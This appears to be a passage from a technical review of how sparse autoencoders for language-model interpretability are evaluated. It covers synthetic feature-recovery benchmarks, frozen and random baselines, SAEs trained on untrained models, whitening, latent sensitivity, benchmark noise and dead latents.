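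The synthetic experiment by Korznikov and colleagues shows how large this effect can be. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation a sum of about 20 of them, with strengths that varied moderately around 1. The features fired independently. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the data. The researchers measured recovery of each true feature by its highest cosine similarity with any decoder direction.

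When all features fired equally often, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. For BatchTopK, only three features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. In a second setting, firing frequencies ranged from about one in 16 inputs to one in 300,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three 7–9%, nearly all among the most frequent. Matryoshka found slightly more mid-frequency features but missed some of the most frequent ones.

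The distribution of feature frequencies explains much of the second result. The most frequent 8% of features supply about 55% of the variance and the rarest half supply 0.7%, so an SAE could miss the rarest half of the true dictionary and lose less than one point of explained variance. But frequency doesn't fully explain the scores of the three weaker SAEs. Capturing the top 8% perfectly and nothing else would explain only about 55% of the variance, and these SAEs explain 71%. The rest has to come from latents that stand in for features they don't match.

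A dictionary with wrong features can reconstruct better partly because the space is crowded. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, chance overlaps make several dozen inactive features look as strongly present as a typical active one. An encoder that uses the correct directions would therefore often activate the wrong latents, which reduces the advantage of having the correct directions.

TopK's result with equal frequencies shows that the features could still be recovered. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on every input leaves less room for alternative solutions than the looser limits of the other designs. That is plausible, but one could have predicted the opposite, because the number of active features varied between inputs, typically from 15 to 25, and BatchTopK, unlike TopK, can adjust to this variation.

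### SynthSAEBench

Independent features in 100 dimensions are a long way from what a language model is likely to contain. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger and more structured test. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and its generator produces each activation in five steps:

1. Decide which features fire, using individual frequencies between 40% and 0.05% and weak random correlations.
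2. Switch off every feature whose parent is inactive. The hierarchy consists of 128 trees and covers 10,880 features, so that a feature like "golden retriever" can fire only if one like "dog" does.
3. If several children of the same parent are active, keep one at random.
4. Draw a strength for each remaining feature, and scale each child's strength with that of its parent.
5. Add up the feature directions, weighted by their strengths, plus a constant vector.

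On average, 34 features are active. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, which is fewer than the number of features, because an SAE for a language model presumably also has fewer latents than the model has features.

The benchmark compares explained variance with two measures of correctness. The first pairs each latent with a different true feature to maximize total similarity, then averages the absolute cosines of the pairs. The second treats each latent as a detector of its nearest true feature. It combines precision (how often the feature is present when the latent fires) and recall (how often the latent fires when the feature is present) into an F1 score, where 1 is perfect.

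Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds each. Matryoshka SAEs had the best scores on both measures of correctness but poor explained variance. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one at a time, had the highest explained variance but did poorly on correctness. BatchTopK and JumpReLU scored similarly on all three measures. Raising L0 increased recall and lowered precision.

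The best SAE averaged an F1 score of only about 0.88. Supervised linear classifiers, trained on the same activations with the true labels, averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The two averages don't cover exactly the same features, but the gap suggests that the activations contain much of the information missing from the latents, in a form that a linear classifier can easily extract.

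The matching-pursuit result is the clearest case of reconstruction improving while the features get worse. This SAE starts with the whole activation as its remainder $\mathbf{r}_0$. At each step it finds the decoder direction $\mathbf{d}$ with the largest dot product with the remainder, and subtracts that part:

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} = \mathbf{r}_t - (\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{r}_t)\,\mathbf{d} .$$

An ordinary encoder computes all its outputs from the original activation at once, so it can't correct for what the other latents have already explained. A matching-pursuit SAE makes this correction at every step. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the same number of features. Fewer dimensions mean more overlap between features, which lowered explained variance for the other SAEs. For the matching-pursuit SAE, explained variance rose with overlap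 while both measures of correctness fell.

A step-by-step search benefits from a small space. By a rough calculation, the best of 4,096 random directions accounts for about 5% of a vector's squared length in 256 dimensions, but just under 1% in 1,536. In the smaller space, 25 such steps can remove a large part of the activation even if none of the directions is correct.

Korznikov and colleagues ran their four kinds of SAE on the same benchmark. The table shows explained variance and the average cosine similarity between true features and their best matches, at two L0 settings.

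| SAE | Explained variance, L0 of 20 | Average best cosine, L0 of 20 | Explained variance, L0 of 100 | Average best cosine, L0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 89.7% | 0.64 | 94.7% | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 84.4% | 0.44 | 88.9% | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 79.9% | 0.32 | 89.1% | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 77.3% | 0.31 | 84.0% | 0.38 |

Korznikov and colleagues read these numbers as confirming their earlier finding. The gap between explained variance and recovery is large, with JumpReLU explaining 84% of the variance at an average best cosine of 0.44. But explained variance ranks the four SAEs in the same order as recovery at an L0 of 20, and in almost the same order at 100. It was therefore a good way to compare how well these SAEs had recovered features, even though it was a poor guide to how much each had recovered.

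Matryoshka ranks last here but first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's runs. The two groups measured recovery differently, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had also changed the Matryoshka training loss to keep more latents alive on this benchmark. Rankings of SAE designs on synthetic data therefore depend on the recovery measure and training details as well as on the designs. The table also fits the claim that setting L0 too low is worse than setting it too high, since all four SAEs recovered more at an L0 of 100 than at 20, even though 20 is closer to the true value of 34.

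### Whether the results carry over to real models

Nobody knows how closely any of these data resemble real activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that they don't know the right number of features, strength of correlation or depth of hierarchy for a language model, and that real networks may have properties no one has thought to include. They defend the benchmark as a minimum requirement. SAEs assume that activations are sums of feature directions, so a design that fails when this is true by construction is unlikely to work on a real model. Korznikov and colleagues make a similar argument for their simpler data. They think a more realistic setting would only be harder.

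Neither argument accounts for the possibility that synthetic data is harder than real data. In Korznikov and colleagues' 100-dimensional experiment, a feature and its nearest neighbour have a cosine similarity of about 0.36 by chance. The figure is about 0.15 in SynthSAEBench, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would produce the same figure in a space the size of Gemma-2-2B's. If that estimate is roughly right, features are much more crowded in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment than in a real model, and its recovery rates of 7–9% may underestimate recovery on real data.

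The objection matters less when testing the claim that good reconstruction proves a dictionary correct, because one counterexample refutes that claim and the two-feature example provides one. But synthetic data cannot show what share of the latents in a real SAE are wrong.

Some of the patterns appear in language models. Matryoshka SAEs score well on SAEBench despite worse reconstruction, and matching-pursuit SAEs show the reverse. But TopK's large advantage does not seem to carry over. Korznikov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and found that versions whose encoder or decoder directions stayed at or near random values remained competitive on the standard tests, as they had for other designs. They conclude that TopK's better recovery was an artefact of the simplified data.

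That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The true features of Gemma-2-2B are unknown, so the comparison could not measure whether the SAEs recovered them. It relied instead on tests that, according to Korznikov and colleagues, cannot show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. If those tests are uninformative, a TopK SAE could have recovered many real features and still not scored unusually well.

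Repeated training gives better evidence against TopK. In Delisle and Tan's TopK SAEs, only 47–66% of live latents had a close match in a run with a different seed. If each run had recovered nearly all of the model's features, far more latents would have matched. However, an SAE with fewer latents than the model has features could learn a different set of correct features each time, so the low match rate doesn't show that the unmatched latents are wrong.

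## Comparing with random dictionaries, untrained models and other benchmarks

Even when nobody knows a model's true features, you can check whether a high score is meaningful by giving the same test to an SAE that had little chance of learning them. If it scores as well as an ordinary SAE, a high score is not evidence that the ordinary SAE learned the features. Researchers have made this comparison either by keeping part of the SAE random or by training ordinary SAEs on language models with random weights.

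### Three frozen baselines

Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines, each of which restricts one part of the SAE during training:

- The frozen decoder keeps every decoder direction at its random starting value, while the encoder learns when each latent fires. The starting directions come from a Gaussian with the same covariance as real activations, scaled to length one.
- The soft-frozen decoder starts from directions spread evenly over the whole space and lets them train. After each step, it pulls back any direction whose cosine with its starting value has dropped below 0.8.
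- The frozen encoder keeps the encoder directions at random values, so training can change only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

Everything else was the same as for the ordinary SAE, including the 500 million training tokens and their order. The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. "Editing" is the RAVEL score.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy, one latent | Probing accuracy, five latents | Editing |
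|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 72.1% | 84.9% | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 65.9% | 72.3% | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 69.2% | 79.7% | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 63.8% | 73.1% | 0.641 |

The fully trained SAE had an average auto-interpretability score of 0.90, and the soft-frozen SAE averaged 0.88. Guessing would score 0.5. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7.

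### Whether the baselines match trained SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines "match" fully trained SAEs. Their main comparison uses whichever baseline did best on each test, which is the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen decoder for editing. No single baseline does well on every test. The soft-frozen SAE's probing accuracy is six points lower than that of fully trained SAEs with one latent and almost 13 points lower with five. The frozen decoder does better at probing, but its editing score is 0.17 lower than that of fully trained SAEs.

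The gaps in reconstruction are larger than they look from explained variance. The soft-frozen SAE leaves 21.5% of the variance unexplained, compared with 14.8% for the trained SAE, so its squared error is 45% higher. The SAE with a frozen decoder has about 2.9 times the trained SAE's squared error, and the one with a frozen encoder has about 3.5 times.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested the gaps for statistical significance. They compared BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs with five baselines each (the three above plus two with different starting directions) at two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, for 30 comparisons in total. The trained SAE was significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on one-latent probing in 21 and on editing in 20. Explained variance therefore separated trained from frozen SAEs more reliably than probing and editing, the tests meant to make up for its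 weaknesses.

However, this doesn't show that explained variance detects correct features. Training minimises reconstruction error, and freezing part of the SAE leaves fewer parameters to adjust, so a partly frozen SAE should reconstruct worse whether or not the fully trained one has found correct features.

Most of the evidence that baselines match trained SAEs comes from the soft-frozen decoder. In the six comparisons with that baseline, the trained SAE was significantly better in two on probing and in none on editing. In the other 24 comparisons, it was significantly better in 19 on probing and in 20 on editing. A non-significant result is weak evidence of equality here, because probing scores often varied by about 0.03 between seeds, and with three seeds per SAE, a gap has to be roughly 0.05 to reach significance.

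In some settings, a trained SAE scores only slightly higher than a failed baseline on the editing test. One JumpReLU baseline on Llama-3-8B had an explained variance of zero and probing accuracy at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. A close score between a baseline and the trained SAE at that layer therefore shows very little. The comparison at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B is more informative because the worst baseline scored 0.400 there and the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.720.

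### How far a soft-frozen direction can turn

Korznikov and colleagues argue that soft-frozen directions are too close to random to represent real features. They calculate that the chance of a given feature having a cosine of at least 0.8 with any of the 73,728 starting directions is below $10^{-315}$. This rules out an exact match between a decoder direction and the feature, but not a partial one.

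Let $\mathbf{r}$ be a starting direction and $\mathbf{t}$ a target direction, both of length one. In 2,304 dimensions two random directions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02, so treat $\mathbf{r}$ and $\mathbf{t}$ as exactly perpendicular. The direction

$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{t}$$

also has length one. Its cosine with $\mathbf{r}$ is 0.8, which the rule allows, and its cosine with $\mathbf{t}$ is 0.6. Every latent can therefore turn by 37 degrees towards any target that helps reconstruction, and end up about 30 times closer to it in cosine than chance would put it. The best-placed of the 73,728 starting directions already has a cosine of about 0.09 with the target, so it can reach about 0.67. These figures are arithmetic about what the rule permits. They are not measurements of where the directions went.

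If the limit is $\tau$ instead of 0.8, the largest cosine with a perpendicular target is $\sqrt{1-\tau^2}$. The table shows the three limits that Korznikov and colleagues tried, along with their fully frozen decoder with evenly spread starting directions, which corresponds to a limit of 1.

| Lowest cosine allowed with the start | Highest cosine possible with a target | Explained variance | Probing accuracy, one latent | Editing |
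|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 78.5% | 65.9% | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 73.4% | 63.9% | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 69.1% | 63.7% | 0.681 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 43.0% | 66.9% | 0.562 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise that probing and editing scores change little across the first three rows. But explained variance is 26 points higher and the editing score 0.12 higher in the second-to-last row, which allows a turn of only 18 degrees, than in the last. Much of the soft-frozen SAE's success therefore depends on the movement the rule allows. The baseline shows that decoder directions can pass these tests while pointing only partly towards anything useful. This is a problem for anyone who treats a decoder direction as the feature itself, but it is a weaker claim than that random directions pass.

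### Some tests ignore the decoder

Auto-interpretability and sparse probing depend only on when latents fire and how strongly. The encoder can still learn both when the decoder is frozen, so the autoencoder can do well on these tests even if its decoder directions are meaningless.

Chanin demonstrated this with a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. He shuffled the decoder directions among the latents, so each latent fired as before but added another latent's direction to the output. He also made a version with random weights and a threshold that gave it nearly the same L0 as the original SAE.

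| SAE | Probing accuracy, five latents | Auto-interpretability | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.8% | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 85.7% | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 74.4% | 0.694 | 0.291 |

Shuffling sharply lowered the editing score but had no effect on probing or auto-interpretability. The frozen encoder is therefore the more relevant baseline for those two tests, and it did clearly worse than the trained SAE on both.

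In the last row, a completely random SAE scored 0.694 on auto-interpretability, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and the original SAE scored only about 0.10 higher. A published auto-interpretability score of 0.8 therefore means little without the score of a random SAE on the same model. The random SAE probably scores this well because a random direction still responds more strongly to some kinds of token than to others, and its latent fires only on the strongest responses.

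### SAEs on untrained transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They used Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained TopK SAEs with $k = 32$ on the residual stream of five versions of each model:

- the normal trained model
- the model with every weight matrix replaced by Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance
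- the same, but with the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input and output) left in place
- the model at the start of its training, before it had learned anything
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding

The control removes all information about the text, because the same word gets a different vector each time it occurs. To measure auto-interpretability, Heap and colleagues marked tokens in a passage and asked a language model to judge, from the latent's description, whether they had marked the right tokens. They scored 100 latents per SAE.

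The randomised models scored much closer to the trained model than to the control. Explained variance, cosine similarity and other standard measures showed broadly the same pattern. An SAE can therefore reconstruct well and have interpretable latents even if the model it was trained on has learned nothing.

The likely reason is that text has a sparse structure of its own, which a random network passes on. Suppose the vectors that enter a layer are sparse sums of feature directions, $\mathbf{x} = \sum_j a_j \mathbf{f}_j$. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

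$$W\mathbf{x} = \sum_j a_j\,(W\mathbf{f}_j),$$

which has the same sparse coefficients and new directions. Heap and colleagues found in toy examples that this structure can also survive a small random network with nonlinear functions, and that such a network might even strengthen it. They left open which effect matters more in transformers.

The latents of random and trained models do differ in what they respond to. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how a latent's total activation was spread over different tokens in the passages that activate it most. The entropy is zero for a latent that fires on a single token, such as "the", and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight tokens. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, which fits the idea that later layers represent more abstract properties. In randomised models, it was generally lower and did not show the same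 rise with depth. SAEs on random models mostly found latents for individual tokens, which are easy to describe and therefore score well.

Loss recovered is meaningful only for the trained model, because a random model predicts text very badly with or without an SAE. Explained variance may measure different things in trained and untrained models, because Delisle and Tan found that PC1 dominates the middle layers of trained Pythia-160M but not of untrained copies. SAEs for the two models could therefore have similar total explained variance but very different content FVU.

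Heap and colleagues' result doesn't show that latents from trained models are meaningless. Even in a random transformer, a latent for "the" correctly describes something in the activations. But evidence for a claim about what a model learned should include a measure that distinguishes the trained model from a random one, and neither explained variance nor average auto-interpretability reliably does so.

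### Whitening improves probing and worsens reconstruction

The Matryoshka SAEs in SAEBench showed that reconstruction and other tests can favour different designs. Whitening the activations produces a similar conflict between tests, even when the SAE design stays the same. Whitening subtracts the mean from the activations, rotates them onto their principal components and divides each component by its standard deviation. Every component then has a variance of 1, so in Gemma-2-2B the first principal component would hold only 1/2,304 of the total variance.

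Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, trained ReLU and TopK SAEs with and without whitening on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, at two widths and several sparsity levels. They scored them with SAEBench, which includes two tests that this section has not yet described:

- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier to recognise one attribute, such as profession, on data where it always goes together with another, such as gender. The test sets the latents most associated with gender to zero and measures how much of the resulting bias disappears.
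- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains a classifier for each of several classes and sets to zero the latents that matter most for one of them. The score is how much more that classifier suffers than the others.

The table gives averages over all settings, with 20 latents set to zero in SCR and TPP.

| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 81.3% | 77.2% | 83.7% | 79.4% |
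| Loss recovered | 98.0% | 95.4% | 99.0% | 96.8% |
| Probing accuracy, one latent | 75.7% | 81.2% | 75.4% | 80.9% |
| SCR | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| TPP | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

With whitening, probing accuracy rose by more than five points for both kinds of SAE, while explained variance fell by about four. Selecting SAEs by one metric or the other would therefore lead to opposite decisions about whether to use whitening.

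The average share of the loss that the SAE failed to recover rose from 2.0% to 4.6% with ReLU and from 1.0% to 3.2% with TopK. Sarawatula and Klindt call the drop in reconstruction quality modest, but the loss recovered metric makes it look smaller than it is.

The TopK comparison is more reliable because both SAEs in a pair had the same L0. For ReLU, Sarawatula and Klindt instead matched the strength of the L1 penalty. Whitening changes the scale on which the penalty acts, so the whitened SAE may have had a different L0, which could account for some of the gains in SCR and TPP. Neither score changed significantly with TopK.

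The reason for the trade-off isn't clear either. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that it arises because whitening gives equal importance to every direction, including noisy ones. But they describe undoing the whitening before computing the reconstruction error, which would restore each direction's original weight in that part of the loss. The trade-off may instead come from how whitening affects the encoder, the sparsity penalty and training.

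### Wider SAEs have less sensitive latents

Explained variance usually improves as an SAE gets wider, but its latents can become less dependable. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) defines a latent's sensitivity as the probability that it fires on text similar to the text that already activates it. A latent that fires only on harmful requests looks perfectly interpretable from the examples that activate it, even if it misses half of all harmful requests and is therefore a poor detector of them.

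Their test has four steps:

1. Collect 15 short passages on which the latent fires.
2. Ask a language model to write ten new passages with the same property, without giving it a description of the latent.
3. Run the new passages through the original model and the SAE.
4. Record the fraction on which the latent fires.

Leaving out the description matters because a description that is too broad would produce passages on which the latent should not fire.

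In the Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, average sensitivity was 0.92–0.94 at a width of about 65,000 latents and 0.85–0.87 at about a million. Sensitivity also fell with width in all seven kinds of SAE that Tian and colleagues took from SAEBench, including Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues designed partly to avoid the problems of large dictionaries. At a fixed width, sensitivity rose with L0. Raising L0 therefore tends to improve both sensitivity and explained variance, while widening the dictionary improves explained variance but lowers sensitivity.

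Tian and colleagues checked the quality of the new passages by asking human raters to compare passages with a latent's real examples, without telling them whether each passage had activated the latent. The raters judged 79% of the passages that failed to activate the latent indistinguishable from the examples, and 83% of those that did activate it.

Sensitivity also provides information that auto-interpretability scores do not. Of 1,347 latents with an auto-interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 of those fired on at most a fifth. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.24.

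Absorption, which also gets worse with width, would produce this pattern. But the averages cover only some of the latents. Tian and colleagues excluded latents that fired too rarely to supply 15 examples in two million tokens, and latents that often stopped firing when the surrounding text was shortened. This removed 51% of latents at the smaller Gemma Scope width and 79% at the larger one. The decline among the remaining latents persisted after controlling for firing frequency, but nobody has measured the sensitivity of the excluded ones.

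### How reliable the benchmarks are

If explained variance and a benchmark disagree, the benchmark may be wrong. Chanin audited SAEBench to check how much each score varies for reasons unrelated to the SAE's quality.

He first ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, then used the variation to calculate the smallest difference between two single runs that would be statistically reliable. For one-latent probing on the original five datasets, it was 0.035. The gap of 0.029 between Korznikov and colleagues' trained SAE and their frozen decoder is smaller than this, although they averaged over three seeds, which reduces the noise. Whitening's average gain of 0.055 is larger. With a newer suite of 113 probing tasks, the smallest reliable difference was 0.004.

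Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs for 1.5 billion tokens each and tested them at many checkpoints during training. For each measure, he divided the spread between the four SAEs by the random variation between checkpoints of one SAE. A ratio near 1 means the choice of checkpoint affects the ranking about as much as the choice of SAE does.

| Measure | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Squared error and explained variance | 14.2 |
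| KL divergence | 10.4 |
| Larger probing suite | 5.4–6.6 |
| Original probing test, one latent | 4.2 |
| Editing (RAVEL) | 2.6 |
| Auto-interpretability | 1.8 |

More seriously, SCR and TPP scores could get worse as training continued. TPP fell during training for all four SAEs when 50 or more latents were set to zero, and SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs at the standard setting of ten latents. Relying on these scores would therefore lead to stopping training early, even though reconstruction, probing and auto-interpretability all continued to improve.

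Chanin then compared the scores with the truth on synthetic data from SynthSAEBench. SAEs whose decoder directions matched the true features better generally got higher probing scores, with rank correlations of 0.49 to 0.87 when the classifier could use 16 latents and the concepts involved features within the SAE's capacity. But probing was poor at distinguishing good SAEs from very good ones. On single features, almost every SAE had an accuracy above 99%, although the average similarity of their decoder directions to the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

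At its standard setting, TPP had almost no correlation with how well the decoder directions matched the true features. SCR's correlation was 0.65 when ten latents were set to zero and −0.64 when 500 were. Even with ten, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests. The ReLU gains in SCR and TPP that Sarawatula and Klindt report are therefore weak evidence for whitening, and their main evidence is from probing.

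SAEs in real development are often much more alike than the four in that comparison. Chanin also trained four Matryoshka SAE designs, each from three seeds, that differed only in how many nested widths, from one to four, were sampled at each training step. Only seven of 34 scores clearly distinguished differences between the designs from random variation. Those seven included squared error, explained variance, RAVEL's main score and two versions of the larger probing suite. On nine of the other scores, a different design scored best with each seed.

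The scores' rankings were moderately correlated when the SAEs were very different (average rank correlation 0.44), but barely correlated for the four similar Matryoshka SAEs (0.08). A small improvement on one benchmark from one training run may therefore reflect little more than the choice of seed.

Squared error ranked the four Matryoshka designs in the same order in all three seeds, with the fewest nested widths first. But each extra width adds a training objective that competes with reconstructing the full activation, so this order may only reflect how much the extra objectives worsen reconstruction. Chanin did not compare squared error with the ground truth in his synthetic test, and in the earlier SynthSAEBench experiments, the matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed best but recovered features poorly. Squared error can therefore detect small differences between SAEs reliably and still rank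 the one with worse features higher.

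## Counting latents that fire never or too often

Unlike probing and editing scores, which describe an SAE as a whole, firing frequencies describe each latent separately. A single pass over some text is enough to measure them. A latent that never fires is wasted capacity. There is now evidence that some latents that fire on as many as a third of all tokens represent something the language model uses, although such frequent firing looks like a failure because an SAE is supposed to be sparse.

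### The firing-frequency histogram

The firing frequency of latent $i$ is $p_i = c_i/N$, where $c_i$ is the number of tokens on which the latent is non-zero when the SAE runs on $N$ tokens of held-out text. A histogram of $\log_{10} p_i$, with one entry per latent, shows how these frequencies are distributed. It uses a logarithm because most frequencies are tiny. If the average latent fires on 0.2% of tokens, a linear axis from 0 to 100% puts almost the whole dictionary in the first bar. Latents that never fire need a separate bar because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

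Four latents from an imaginary sample of 10 million tokens would appear as follows:

| Firings | Frequency | Position on the axis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none observed | separate bar |
| 8 | 0.00008% | −6.1 |
| 20,000 | 0.2% | −2.7 |
| 3,000,000 | 30% | −0.5 |

The left end of the histogram is imprecise. A count of 8 has a sampling error of about $\sqrt{8}$, or 35%, so a second sample could easily give 5 or 11. The right end is precise, but the dense latents there matter more than they appear to at a glance. The frequencies of all latents add up to L0, so summing those above 10% gives the dense latents' contribution. If an SAE has an L0 of 50, and 60 of its latents fire on 40% of tokens on average, those 60 account for 24 of the 50 latents active on a typical token, which leaves 26 for the rest of the dictionary. An SAE with the same L0 and no dense latents has almost twice as many sparse latents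 active on each token, so the two SAEs aren't equally sparse in any useful sense.

The choice of tokens affects frequencies as well as explained variance. A latent that fires only on the first token of each passage has a frequency of 0.8% in passages of 128 tokens and 0.1% in passages of 1,024.

### When to call a latent dead

Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens, a convention they took from researchers at Anthropic. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) uses the same window for SAEs trained on all layers of a language model at once. Firing at any layer counts, so each latent in a six-layer model gets 60 million chances to fire. Korznikov and colleagues set the limit at a firing frequency of one in a million. Of the four latents above, only the first is dead by Gao and colleagues' rule, but the first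 two are dead by Korznikov and colleagues'.

The count also depends on the size of the sample. If a latent fires independently on each token with probability $p$, the chance that it never fires in $N$ tokens is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}.$$

| True frequency | Looks dead in 1 million tokens | In 10 million | In 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1 million | 37% | 0.005% | 0% |
| One in 10 million | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
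| One in 100 million | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A latent that fires on average once in 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of looking dead in a sample of that size. If a latent never fires in $N$ tokens, you can conclude with 95% confidence only that its frequency is below about $3/N$.

These small probabilities can add up to a large error across a dictionary. If an SAE had no dead latents, and its latents' firing frequencies were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one in a thousand tokens to one in 100 million, about 35% of the latents would look dead in a sample of a million tokens, 16% in 10 million and 2% in 100 million.

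Real firings are not independent, which makes rare latents easier to miss. A latent for a rare topic may fire many times in one document and then not again for a long time. If a latent averages one firing per 10 million tokens and its firings are independent, a sample of 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of missing it. If it fires in bursts of ten, the same sample contains 0.1 bursts on average, and the chance of missing it rises to 90%. The kind of text matters too, since a latent for Arabic script will look dead on English news.

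One way to tell rare latents from dead ones is to measure how close each came to firing. In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, this is the gap between the latent's highest pre-activation in the sample and its threshold. A latent that nearly reached its threshold may fire in a larger sample, while one that stayed far below it on every token is probably dead.

Synthetic data remove the ambiguity because the frequencies of the true features are known. On SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso counted latents that never fired in a million samples. The rarest feature has a frequency of about 0.05%, so a latent that detected it properly would fire about 500 times. Yet at an L0 of 15, BatchTopK SAEs and especially Matryoshka SAEs had many latents that looked dead because they fired far too rarely for the sample to catch them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that training settled into a poor local minimum.

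### How latents die and what revives them

Training changes each weight in proportion to a gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. Write $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$ for the reconstruction error on one token and $\mathbf{w}_i$ for a latent's encoder direction. In a ReLU SAE, the gradients of the squared error are

$$\frac{\partial \lVert\mathbf{e}\rVert^2}{\partial \mathbf{d}_i} = -2\,z_i\,\mathbf{e}, \qquad \frac{\partial \lVert\mathbf{e}\rVert^2}{\partial \mathbf{w}_i} = \begin{cases} -2\,(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{e})\,\mathbf{x} & \text{if } z_i > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

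A latent gets no gradient from a token on which it doesn't fire, so it learns nothing from that token. If it stops firing on all tokens, it stops learning altogether.

An L1 penalty can start this process because it lowers the output of every active latent, and weak ones may drop below zero on every input. In a TopK SAE, a latent can die without any penalty. In the earlier example, with encoder outputs of 3.2, 3.9 and 5.04 and $k = 1$, only the third latent fires, so only it improves. If most tokens resemble this one, the other two can recover only by accident, for instance if later training lowers the third latent's output.

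In 2024, Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures, which made reconstruction substantially worse and wasted computation. They also cited an Anthropic SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive.

Bricken and colleagues used the earliest remedy, resampling, which periodically gives dead latents new weights during training. The new weights typically point towards activations that the SAE reconstructs badly. A later method, ghost gradients, gives dead latents an artificial gradient so that they keep learning. Chaudhry and colleagues object that such methods don't follow from the training objective and require extra computation.

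One of the two other remedies Gao and colleagues used was to start training with each latent's encoder direction equal to its decoder direction. This probably helps because each latent then fires on activations that its decoder direction can reconstruct. If the two directions were unrelated, a latent would often add something unhelpful to the reconstruction, and training would push its output down.

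Their second remedy was an auxiliary loss, which makes dead latents predict the error that the live ones leave. Lawson and colleagues write the full loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{FVU} + \alpha\,\lVert \mathbf{e} - \hat{\mathbf{e}} \rVert^2 ,$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{e}}$ is a reconstruction of the error from the dead latents with the largest encoder outputs. They follow Gao and colleagues in setting $\alpha$ to 1/32 and using roughly half as many dead latents as the activation has coordinates, rounded to a power of two. For Gemma-2-2B that would be 1,024.

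The two-number example shows what the extra term does. The activation was $(3.2,\ 3.9)$, and the third latent left an error of $(0.176,\ -0.132)$. A dead latent with encoder and decoder direction $(0.8,\ -0.6)$ has an encoder output of

$$0.8 \times 3.2 - 0.6 \times 3.9 = 0.22,$$

and $0.22 \times (0.8,\ -0.6)$ is exactly the missing piece. The ordinary loss gives this latent no gradient because 0.22 ranks far below 5.04. The auxiliary loss leaves the live latents out of the ranking, so a dead latent with a slightly different direction would get a gradient towards this one.

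With both remedies, 7% of the 16 million latents in Gao and colleagues' largest SAE were still dead, which is more than a million latents.

The best remedy for dead latents depends on the SAE's design. The innermost level of a Matryoshka SAE leaves a much larger error than the full SAE does, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave each nested level its own auxiliary loss. This left fewer dead latents and improved the SAEs, particularly at low L0, but some latents still died. Dead latents were not a problem in their ReLU SAEs, even without an auxiliary loss, as long as the L1 penalty rose gradually over the first third of training.

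### Feature starvation

Chaudhry and colleagues argue that latents die for a geometric reason, which none of these remedies addresses. They call the problem feature starvation. For a fixed dictionary, each activation has a best set of latent values, the one that minimises the squared error plus the L1 penalty. Finding these values exactly takes an iterative search, but an SAE's encoder has to approximate them in a single step. The approximation is hard if a small change in the activation completely changes the best values.

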